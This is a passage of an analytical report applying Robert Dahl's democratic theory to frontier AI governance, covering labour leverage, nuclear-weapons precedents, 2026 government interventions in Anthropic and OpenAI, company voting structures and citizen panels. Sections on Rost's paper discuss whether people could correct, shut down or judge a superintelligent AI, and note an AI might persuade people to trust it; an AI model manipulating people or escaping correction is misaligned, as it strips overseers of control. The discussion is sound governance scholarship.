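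This reply is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI labs, which have few old procedures to replace and staff who are keen to use the technology. By Anthropic's own measure, cited by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised Claude, and it supplied some of the ratings behind the measure. Even so, the loop could speed up inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Slow diffusion also gives voters time to respond, but it does not guarantee that they will.

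People may also gain new kinds of leverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, over 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The sanction was very effective, but the staff used it to restore their chief executive, and the public had no part in it. Employees' leverage may not last. In a 2026 survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Electricians and the neighbours of data centres also have leverage, mostly before a site is finished.

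Legal rights are a further safeguard because many do not depend on work. Retired people can vote, own property and sue, and in the United States they vote at higher rates than the young. Politicians are careful about cutting their pensions even though few pensioners could strike. This is good evidence that people can keep political power after they stop working. But pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who expect to retire one day and have their own reasons to uphold the rules. Nobody has seen what happens when almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

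Law also needs someone to enforce it. A court order against a government normally works because officials obey it, or because the government fears the consequences of defying it. If AI systems did the officials' work, the order's effect would depend on whether the systems followed the law over the instructions of whoever ran them.

### What the labour market can show

If employers stop needing people, unemployment should eventually rise. In 2024, the second full year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, American unemployment averaged about 4 per cent, which is low by historical standards. But agents that could do several hours of research unaided came later, so the low rate is weak evidence about their effect on jobs.

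Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are an unreliable guide to how much human labour it has replaced. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or replace people without announcing why. Layoff figures also exclude firms that stop hiring graduates but don't lay anyone off.

Labour's share of American income has drifted down since about 1970, which looks more worrying. A falling share is consistent with the intelligence curse, but this decline began decades before people used chatbots at work. An investment boom that raises profits would also lower labour's share, even if employers still needed every worker.

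Even perfect figures could not settle the argument yet, because high employment before AI can do most jobs is compatible with both views. Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine are describing a time when AI has reached that point, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow.

Employment is also only an indirect measure of whether people can still put pressure on those in power by refusing to work or cooperate, which is what matters to Dahl's theory. The sources of tax revenue would be a better guide. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which come largely from wages, supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, so the government still had a strong financial interest in people having jobs. If most of its money came from a few AI companies, it would have more reason to listen to those companies than to workers. Researchers could also track whether strikes still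 stop production, and how many officials and soldiers have to cooperate before a government can carry out an unpopular order.

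## Rule by experts and the control of dangerous technology

A government needs the cooperation of very few people to launch a nuclear weapon. Long before frontier AI, nuclear weapons therefore raised the question of whether a democracy can control a technology that lets a small group make a decision with enormous consequences. Dahl studied this question early in his career and returned to it in the 1980s.

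### Atomic energy as an exception

In 1946 Congress passed a law transferring the atomic programme from the army to a five-member civilian commission. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes that law and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. Dahl and the legal scholar Ralph Brown wrote *Domestic Control of Atomic Energy* (1951), which the Social Science Research Council published.

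Two years later, in *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process*, Dahl (1953) judged that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). He thought the rest of politics also fell short of the democratic ideal, since a fairly small number of people decided most policy in every Western democracy. But in atomic energy, secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that could affect more lives than any "old-fashioned authoritarian leader" probably ever had.

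Dahl thought that ending the secrecy would not be enough, because the choices were too difficult for most people to understand. He accepted that elite control might be a passing phase in a healthy democracy, but he feared that atomic energy belonged to a growing class of problems for which traditional theories of democracy "provide no rational answer".

The contributors to the volume that Dahl's essay introduced were already worried about time pressure, and it soon got worse. Bombers took hours to reach the Soviet Union, but the missiles that followed took about half an hour.

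Some of these obstacles damage the pluralist theory more than others. Technical difficulty is the least serious, because a union or an environmental group can hire its own experts. Secrecy is worse, since people cannot organise against a plan they have never heard of. Lack of time rules out bargaining altogether when a president has to make a decision in ten minutes.

### Dahl's case against guardians

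Dahl treated the problem most fully in a short book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). His *Las armas nucleares* (1985) set out the book's main argument for an audience in Chile, which was still under military rule.

Dahl opposed guardianship, which is rule by a minority that claims superior knowledge and virtue, but he started with the case for it. Plato defended guardianship in the *Republic*, Confucius held a similar view, and Lenin claimed the role of guardian for his party. Dahl conceded that the brutal regimes that abused the idea had not refuted it, because democracy would fail an equally harsh test. He also thought the case for guardianship was stronger for nuclear weapons than for almost any other subject, because few policies were so complex and none could harm so many people.

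A guardian would need moral as well as technical knowledge. They would have to judge whether it is ever right to start a nuclear war, or to threaten one in order to prevent it, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were better at answering such questions than anyone else, and he suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

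A supporter of guardianship could reply that the country needs guardians with both kinds of knowledge. Dahl doubted that such people existed, because experts become experts by concentrating on one subject, and no single science covers everything a ruler must know. To test would-be guardians, he proposed asking them for their policies in a dozen fields and letting specialists in each field judge the answers.

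Experts also rely on assumptions about how the world works that are no more scientific than other people's. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics correctly warned that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. In 1982, the American centre that would give warning of an attack still had no reliable emergency power supply. An official who had looked after the briefcase containing the president's launch codes recalled that new presidents got at most one briefing on its contents and could not open it themselves.

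These stories show that experts make mistakes, but not that a less informed public would make fewer. Dahl's argument about risk is stronger. He imagined two strategies. The first will probably prevent nuclear war, but if war comes, it will kill almost every American. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Suppose the chance of war is 5 per cent under the first strategy and 20 per cent under the second. The expected loss is then the same, at 5 per cent of the population:

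0.05 × 1 = 0.20 × 0.25

Experts may be able to improve the estimates of 5 and 20 per cent, but their expertise cannot settle whether a country should prefer a small chance of losing everyone to a larger chance of losing a quarter of the population.

Guardians would have to be trustworthy as well as wise. Dahl distinguished delegated authority, which people can take back, from alienated authority, which they have given up for good. Voters in a democracy can remove officials who abuse delegated authority, but a guardian's subjects would have no remedy short of revolution. Dahl thought twentieth-century authoritarian regimes had shown that subordinates feed such rulers distorted information, and that nobody had found a satisfactory way to choose, train or dismiss those rulers.

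Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's arguments, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl could accept that premise, since unequal ability would justify guardianship only if there were a reliable way to find the ablest people and remove them when they failed.

Dahl concluded that democracy was preferable to guardianship whether one compared them at their worst or at their best. Bad guardians do more harm than a bad democracy, and even perfect guardians would deprive everyone else of a share in making the laws. He added that people learn from their mistakes when they govern themselves, but this argument applies poorly to nuclear weapons because a nuclear war may leave nobody alive to learn from it.

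Dahl's remedy was a better-informed public. According to Schaefer's (1986) *Review of Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl accepted that the public must delegate some decisions, but thought modern technology could bring clear information to every part of the population. He also came to favour panels of randomly chosen citizens. Better communication would help people understand a difficult subject, but would do little to reveal facts that the government keeps secret.

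### Which limits come from the weapons

Recent scholarship separates the limits that nuclear weapons impose on democracy from those that governments have chosen. Presidents hold sole authority to launch so that they can retaliate before incoming missiles land. But van Buuren (2025) points out in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that only retaliation has to be so fast. In 1985 the United States estimated that, after a Soviet attack on Europe, it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough to consult Congress.

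Governments choose to keep much of the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Van Buuren notes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that only France and the United States publish how many warheads they have. No reform could remove some other limits on democratic control. Nobody can reverse a launch, and even if every American and Russian voted on a nuclear war, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say. Van Buuren therefore concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, but that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic.

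This suggests that Dahl's 1953 verdict was a little too sweeping. Congress votes on the weapons budget, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* describes how scientists and statesmen have struggled over arms control in and around the American government since 1946. Pluralist politics had some influence on which weapons the country built and which treaties it signed, but none on the decision to use the weapons.

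Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that help democratic control and in ways that hurt it. A decision to release a model usually takes days or weeks, so speed is a weak reason for excluding the public. But private companies build the models, so much of the important information is a trade secret and may also be a state secret. Lab executives who withhold a model because they understand its dangers better than the public does are also closer to guardians than any elected official is, because voters cannot dismiss them. These comparisons are inferences, and three disputes in 2026 help test them.

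### An export order and an unpublished framework

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To ensure compliance, the company switched both models off for all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

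By Dahl's measure, the government had a great deal of power over this decision. Anthropic would almost certainly have kept selling the models without the order and almost certainly could not sell them under it, so M was close to 1. This is good evidence that a state can still overrule a frontier developer, but weaker evidence that the public can. Voters may remove a president who misuses export controls, but to judge this case they would need to know what the danger was and why it had passed by the end of the month.

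Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gives a less flattering explanation. It calls the new system arbitrary and suggests that the administration may have wanted to punish Anthropic, which had tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of Claude. Either a sincere expert judgement or a grudge could have produced the order, and without a published standard, outsiders had no good way to tell which had.

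Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in saying so then. Still, the request is close to what Dahl's distinction requires, because Congress can amend or repeal a power it has delegated by statute.

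The administration had already begun to set up a different process. On 2 June, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The order called this voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

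That may be right about a formal licence, but the government kept Anthropic's models off the market without one. Later in June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two cases as proof that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best products has good reason to agree to a request, even without a threat. It resembles the mayor who drops a plan because he expects the bank to object.

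In early August the administration reportedly finished the testing framework but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the approach a "shadow AI policy", made without clear rules through interventions in particular companies.

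Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train their models to pass, and a detailed description of a dangerous ability might help someone use it. But these reasons do not apply to the rules. The government could say which models it tests, who makes the decision, how long the decision may take and how a company can appeal without revealing anything dangerous.

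In 1946 the United States at least had a public statute on atomic energy and a commission whose members were publicly known. Dahl still thought democratic control had failed, so publishing the AI framework would be only a first step.

### Secret weaknesses in codes

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

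OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement on 5 December that announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Outsiders cannot tell from this how much power the agency had over the companies, because they do not know which of these steps the companies would have taken anyway.

The request comes close to guardianship. The NSA asks the public to trust a judgement based on knowledge that the public may not have. That is difficult because, in two cases, outsiders took years to learn whether the agency's secrets made people safer or put them at risk. In the 1970s the NSA helped to design an encryption standard, and outside researchers suspected that it had secretly weakened the cipher's internal tables. Around 1990 they discovered that the tables protected against a form of attack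 that the designers had known about and kept quiet. The agency later promoted a method for generating random numbers, and documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the method contained a back door. The American standards institute withdrew it in 2014.

The agency also has conflicting interests, because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. It may sometimes want a weakness in a code to go unrepaired. Technical skill is not enough to decide how to weigh the safety of everyone who uses the code against the value of spying on a few of them.

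The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If so, a pause by two American companies would give defenders less time than it seems and would stop some of the people best placed to design replacements.

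The argument is persuasive about research, but less so about publishing every result immediately. Replacing a widely used code can take years, and publishing a working attack before that is done would help criminals. To meet both concerns, researchers can keep looking for weaknesses but report them first to the people who can fix them. Someone still has to decide who those people are and how long everyone else should wait. So far, the labs and the agency have decided this between themselves, which in Dahl's terms is bargaining among leaders.

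### Overseers who cannot follow the reasoning

In these disputes, independent experts could probably have understood the evidence if they had seen it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what would happen if experts could not understand the evidence, and argues that theories of government take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

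In the paper, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with authority over one limited field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must regularly renew its mandate. The AI is at least trying to do its job. Rost applies six tests to this arrangement.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
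| Non-domination | Can people stop it from interfering in their lives at will? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Can someone demand an explanation and impose a penalty? | Depends mainly on technical progress |
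| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends mainly on technical progress |

Rost's most useful point is that several of these safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can question its governors and a government can replace them. These checks make up for each other's weaknesses, but they all depend on somebody being able to tell whether the bank has done well. If nobody could judge the AI's performance, its explanations would be useless, questioning it would achieve nothing, and nobody would know when to replace it. Similarly, five reviewers with the same blind spot can all miss the same mistake.

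Critics could object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a ruler that nobody understands was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which shows that the tests can distinguish better arrangements from worse ones. This is a fair answer, but it does not prove that these are the right tests for an AI.

A more serious problem with the claim about comparable minds is that people often judge work they could not do themselves. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff gives the example of someone who cannot make shoes but can tell whether a pair fits. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof that they could not have found. Oversight therefore requires only the ability to judge results, which is less demanding than having equal ability. Rost partly accepts this by suggesting that such an AI should work only in fields where people can assess the outcomes.

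How much this helps depends on the decision. Anyone can see whether a bridge stands up, but it is much harder to see whether a fifty-year energy policy was better than the alternatives, especially if the AI helped to choose the statistics used to judge it. Rost's argument is strongest for decisions whose results take a long time to appear or that people judge by conflicting standards. Dahl's moral questions about nuclear war are an example.

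### If an AI had the knowledge

Rost notes that part of Dahl's case against guardians depends on human limits. A sufficiently capable AI might give excellent advice in all of Dahl's dozen fields, so his objection that experts are too specialised would no longer apply. It might also forecast much better than people do, but better forecasts would not settle the choice between the two nuclear strategies, because even exact probabilities do not determine how much risk of total destruction a country should accept.

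A superintelligent AI might know the right answers to moral questions too. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, is willing to assume that moral experts exist, but denies that their knowledge would normally give them a right to rule. The reason to obey an expert is that people will act better by following the expert's instructions than by using their own judgement. That reason holds only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they can answer the moral question themselves. For the expert to govern a country, most of its people must also agree on the same expert.

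People can judge a doctor partly by how many patients recover, but they have to judge a moral expert by comparing the expert's opinions with their own considered views. Those who disagree about war or abortion will therefore tend to choose different experts, and no expert gets authority over them all.

Chatbots can already change some political attitudes, so an AI might overcome this disagreement by persuading everyone to trust it. But agreement that the AI itself had produced would be poor evidence that people had recognised a real expert. This is an inference from Viehoff's argument, which was not about AI.

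Viehoff does allow a more limited kind of authority. If a passenger on a plane has a heart attack and a doctor tells a second passenger how to help, the second passenger ought to do as the doctor says, because the aim of saving a life is already clear. Similarly, once an elected government has decided to reduce deaths from floods, it may have good reason to follow an AI's plan for doing so. That would not entitle the AI to decide how much the country should spend on flood protection instead of hospitals.

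Dahl's worry about virtue would take a different form with an AI. He quoted Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts, but Acton based that warning on observing people, and an AI might have no interest in wealth or flattery. People would still need to know what aims the AI's training had given it and whether the company that trained it could change those aims.

An AI guardian would be harder to remove than human guardians were. Rost describes how a legislature might see an AI do well in one field and hand it another, then another. Each vote would be democratic, and each law would allow a later legislature to take the authority back. But the officials who used to do the work would retire, and their successors would never learn to do it. The authority could become alienated in practice while remaining delegated in law. A government could guard against this by regularly running each service without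 the AI. That would be expensive, but it would show whether the government could still manage on its own.

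## Ways to divide control, from company boards to public institutions

An AI company's voting rules partly determine whether anyone can take authority back from it. The size of a shareholding is a poor guide to power, because the rules can give a large shareholder none and a small one a great deal.

### How often a vote decides

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf examined the county board of Nassau, in suburban New York. Its six members cast 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion together. The member with 21 votes could never change a result, because two large members didn't need those votes, and one large member joined by all three smaller members had at most 56.

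The index named after Banzhaf measures how often a member's vote decides. One lists every way the other members could vote, then counts the share of cases in which this member's vote changes the result. Suppose three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes, and a motion needs more than half. From the smallest shareholder's point of view, the other two can vote in four ways:

- Both vote for the motion, and it passes anyway.
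- Both vote against it, and it fails anyway.
- They disagree, which can happen in two ways, and the smallest shareholder decides.

The smallest shareholder's index is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. The other two also have 0.5, because any two of the three can win a vote together. If one shareholder has 50.1 per cent instead, that shareholder decides every majority vote and has an index of 1, and everyone else has 0.

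Dahl's measure of power, M, gives the same answer if the other members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. With votes of 49, 49 and 2, a motion has a 75 per cent chance of passing if the smallest shareholder supports it and a 25 per cent chance otherwise, so M is 0.5. Real votes are not random in this way, and if the two large shareholders always agreed, the third would never decide anything. The index measures the power that the rules give people before anyone knows who tends to vote together.

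### The founders and the trust at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed the month before, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
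| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Under majority rule, the founders' single share has a Banzhaf index of 1 and the Class A shares have 0. The effective number of voters doesn't show this imbalance, because it would be almost exactly 2 if one person owned all the Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Issuing more shares would not dilute the founders' majority, and a founder could give away 98 per cent of their own shares without losing a say in that majority.

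A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote, or their share follows the split of the Class A votes. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, but six can tie three to three. If each of the six tossed a coin, they would tie in 20 of 64 cases, and public shareholders would decide about 31 per cent of votes. The real figure would be much lower, because founders usually talk before they vote. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days.

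The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trust elects the other four, though one of those seats requires additional approval. If the trust's four directors always voted together, they would have all the power on the board. But directors owe their duties to the company and need not take instructions from whoever elected them. If all seven vote independently, each has a power index of about 0.31.

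A trust that is slow to fill a seat can lose its majority without anyone changing the rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, shortly before the listing, one of the trust's seats was vacant and the charter let the chief executive break ties. With six directors, this gave the chief executive an index of 0.63 and each of the others 0.25. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, the chief executive would have decided the matter.

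The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Four of the five seats were filled at the listing, one of them by the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The founders helped select the original trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". It partly resembles guardianship, because a small group holds authority for its judgement and independence and the public cannot replace it. But the trustees have less power than Dahl's guardians. They cannot run the company or set its strategy, so most of their influence comes from choosing directors.

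### Changing Anthropic's rules

The power to elect directors is weaker if someone else can abolish it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reported that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

The October 2026 filing moved much of this power to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would run the company only once enough founders had left. On this reading, the trust is still a real check, because the founders cannot overrule it alone, and a chief executive who wanted to remove awkward trustees would first have to persuade many other people.

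Public shareholders can be powerless in ordinary votes but have some power over amendments if the charter sets a high enough threshold. Suppose a change needed two-thirds of the general vote, and one person held all the Class A shares. The founders could block the change but could not pass it alone, so the index would be 0.5 for each side instead of 1 and 0.

Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that an investor or group must hold 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a full year before suing and throughout the case. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but their shares have no votes and so presumably do not count. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion the day the offering closed, so few other investors could reach the threshold.

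As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets investors with $2 million of a listed company's shares sue over that duty. The affected people cannot sue over it unless they are also shareholders.

### OpenAI's foundation

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove every director, so its Banzhaf index in board elections is 1. The table compares the two companies, using details from Stokel-Walker and Sharma.

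| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elects the directors | The trust (four) and, usually, the founders (three) | The foundation (all) |
| Normally judges whether a model is safe enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated alternative |
| Special safeguard | The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other AI systems pose anyway | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds |

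Anthropic's safeguard covers the argument that a lab in a race will find most tempting, that holding back is pointless because a rival will go ahead. It does not cover cases where managers underestimate the danger. OpenAI's committee formally has broader power, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so the people who might have to overrule the company often run it themselves. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker quotes, thinks it would be hard for these directors not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

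OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a nonvoting observer.

OpenAI's structure also gives elected officials a say. The committee's authority comes from a memorandum with California's attorney general, whom voters can remove. Control by officials who answer to voters is close to what Dahl meant by polyarchy, though few Californians choose an attorney general based on AI releases. The agreement may not last. If the structure hurts OpenAI's valuation when it goes public, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask to change the agreement.

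Measures of voting power such as the Banzhaf index leave out threats like the one that helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff's threat to leave and pressure from investors brought him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Deploying or using a model does not bring a vote in either company. A bank that has built its help desk on Claude can buy Class A shares, but it would join the 49.9 per cent who cannot win a majority vote. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary subscribers. Customers can complain, leave, or ask a government to step in, and a large deployer can negotiate its contract, but none of these lets them choose a director.

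### Dahl's four defects

Dahl had come to think that organisations cause problems of their own, which complicates what might seem to be the pluralist answer of giving customers their own organisations. He discussed four of these problems in *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982) and again in his 1984 lecture. This report adds the examples from AI.

Organisations can entrench inequality because only some interests have ready access to them. A lab has lawyers and lobbyists, but the job applicants its model helps to reject have probably never met or formed a group.

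Organisations can also produce what Dahl called a "deformed civic consciousness", by strengthening one interest their members share at the expense of wider ones. A construction worker may also be a parent who worries about AI, but their union will mostly talk about jobs building data centres.

Both effects distort the public agenda. Politicians spend their time on proposals that promise quick, visible benefits to a small, well-organised group, and neglect those that would do more good for a larger, unorganised group in the long run. Protecting people not yet born from a dangerous technology is an extreme case of the second kind, because the benefits are distant and the people who would receive them cannot organise.

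Finally, the public can lose control of public matters when private organisations take over decisions that neither voters nor their representatives can reverse. Dahl's examples included Norway's four-sided bargaining and, in the United States, the "iron triangles" of congressional committees, government agencies and interest groups. He thought the triangles might be as decisive as Norway's bargaining in the long run, and harder for the public to see.

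Dahl opposed abolishing independent organisations. He thought a government could suppress them only by also suppressing the institutions of polyarchy, and that dictatorships were worse in any case. In 1984 he admitted that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to reconcile pluralism with democracy. His remedies were partial, and the two most relevant to AI are self-governing firms and citizen panels.

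### Firms that govern themselves

In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it is also justified in governing a firm. He thought everyone who works at a firm should have one vote, whatever their job or savings. The usual objection is that a worker who dislikes the boss can quit more easily than a citizen can leave the state. Dahl replied that leaving a job can also be very hard, and that people's freedom to leave a town is no reason to deny them a vote in it.

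Employee self-government at an AI lab would suit the staff better than the public. It would give safety researchers and engineers a regular way to object to a release without threatening to resign. Anthropic's Class E shares are a small step toward this. But employees who own stock also gain when the company grows, and the people most at risk from a careless release do not work there, so a lab whose staff voted on everything could still be an oligarchy to everyone else.

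In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl considered the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He thought this was probably the best general principle available, but it requires a different electorate for almost every decision. A rule about how a model handles medical questions affects patients, doctors and insurers, and a decision to publish a dangerous model's weights may affect everyone on Earth. No company could hold a worldwide election each time it released a model.

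### Citizens chosen by lot

Citizen panels are a way around the problem of numbers. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens chosen at random. They would study one issue for about a year, hold hearings, commission research and then announce their conclusions. One panel could set the agenda for the others, making it harder for companies or politicians to keep an awkward question off it.

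Ireland tried something similar on a smaller scale with its Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 randomly selected members discussed the country's near-total ban on abortion over five months and recommended ending it. The final decision belonged to the whole electorate, and about two-thirds of voters agreed with the recommendation in a referendum in May 2018. Abortion was a complex and controversial subject, so this is good evidence that ordinary people can handle a difficult issue.

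The process took about eighteen months from the first meeting on abortion to the referendum. Frontier labs may release several models in that time, so a panel could not sensibly approve each one. It could set standing rules instead, such as which dangers require a delay or what evidence a lab must publish, and leave a regulator to apply them.

Capture is harder to prevent, because whoever picks the expert witnesses and writes the briefing papers can steer a panel whose members started out knowing little. Letting opposing sides choose some of the witnesses would help, as would letting the panel commission research. But a panel that cannot demand documents would still have to rely on what the lab chose to publish.

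Deciding who takes part is also difficult. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticises campaigners who want the communities affected by AI to govern it. It asks who defines the community, and points out that the people who attend community meetings are usually activists, academics and professionals. Random selection deals fairly well with unrepresentative attendance, though people can decline an invitation. Somebody still has to define the community by deciding whether to draw names from a city, a country or the world.

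### The power to start and the power to stop

These proposals have different effects, which the Banzhaf index alone would not show. Suppose five labs can each release a dangerous model without anyone's permission. One lab's choice decides the outcome only if the other four hold back, so each lab has an index of 1/16. If all five must instead agree before anyone releases the model, one lab's choice decides the outcome only if the other four say yes, so each lab again has an index of 1/16. But if every lab decided by tossing a coin, the chance of a release would be 97 per cent under the first rule and 3 per cent under the second.

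The sociologist James Coleman dealt with this in 1971 by separating the power to start something from the power to prevent it. Under the first rule, each lab can always start a release but can almost never prevent one, and under the second the reverse is true. For AI, the powers to inspect and to remove leaders also matter, because a veto is of little use to people who cannot inspect what they are voting on, and leaders may ignore an inspector if nobody can remove them. The entries below are inferences from how each arrangement would ordinarily work.

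| Arrangement | Who can start a release | Who can stop it | Who can inspect | Who can remove the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing labs | Each lab | That lab or a government | Outsiders whom the lab or the law lets in | Those who elect its board |
| One joint project | Its governing body | Any partner with a veto | Whoever its founding agreement lets in | The governments behind it |
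| Professional bodies, insurers and buyers | The labs, as now | Each body, but only for use in its own field | Each body, if it makes this a condition of approval | Nobody new |
| Citizen panel | The labs, as now | The panel, if the law gives it a veto | The panel, if it can demand documents | Nobody new |
| Auditors hired by the labs | The labs, as now | Nobody new | The auditors | Nobody new |

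### One joint project or several

Some people who worry about a race to build advanced AI want Western countries to merge their leading labs into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do most things people can. They tentatively concluded that a merger would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would end the race among Western labs, but it might intensify the one with China. They were unsure whether it would improve security, since a single project would have fewer sites to protect but would be a more valuable target for foreign spies.

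The main objection to keeping several labs is that any one of them can make the fatal mistake. A single project with several governing partners would leave only one developer, and each partner could stop a release. If five governments each had a veto, a reckless release would go ahead only if all five mistakenly approved it. But all five would also have to approve a useful release, so one government could hold up a medical model to get its way on an unrelated issue such as trade.

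Supporters of a merger can reply that a good founding agreement would divide control inside the project by limiting vetoes to the most dangerous decisions and setting a deadline for using them. This might work, but the project's leaders will have strong reasons to reinterpret the agreement once they have the most powerful AI in the world. Keeping labs separate also lets outsiders compare them. If one company says that a safety test is impossible and another is already running it, a regulator has good reason to doubt the first.

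Hadshar and Davidson's worry about concentration seems to me the stronger consideration as long as governments can impose common rules on all the labs.

Such rules would remove much of the reason to race without creating a monopoly. If governments cannot impose them, the case for a merger is stronger.

### A balance with four sides

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would divide power more widely. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and trace how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) flow among the four. Their model is the American constitution, with its separated powers and layers of government. They want several centres of authority that continually check one another, instead of rules made after harm has occurred.

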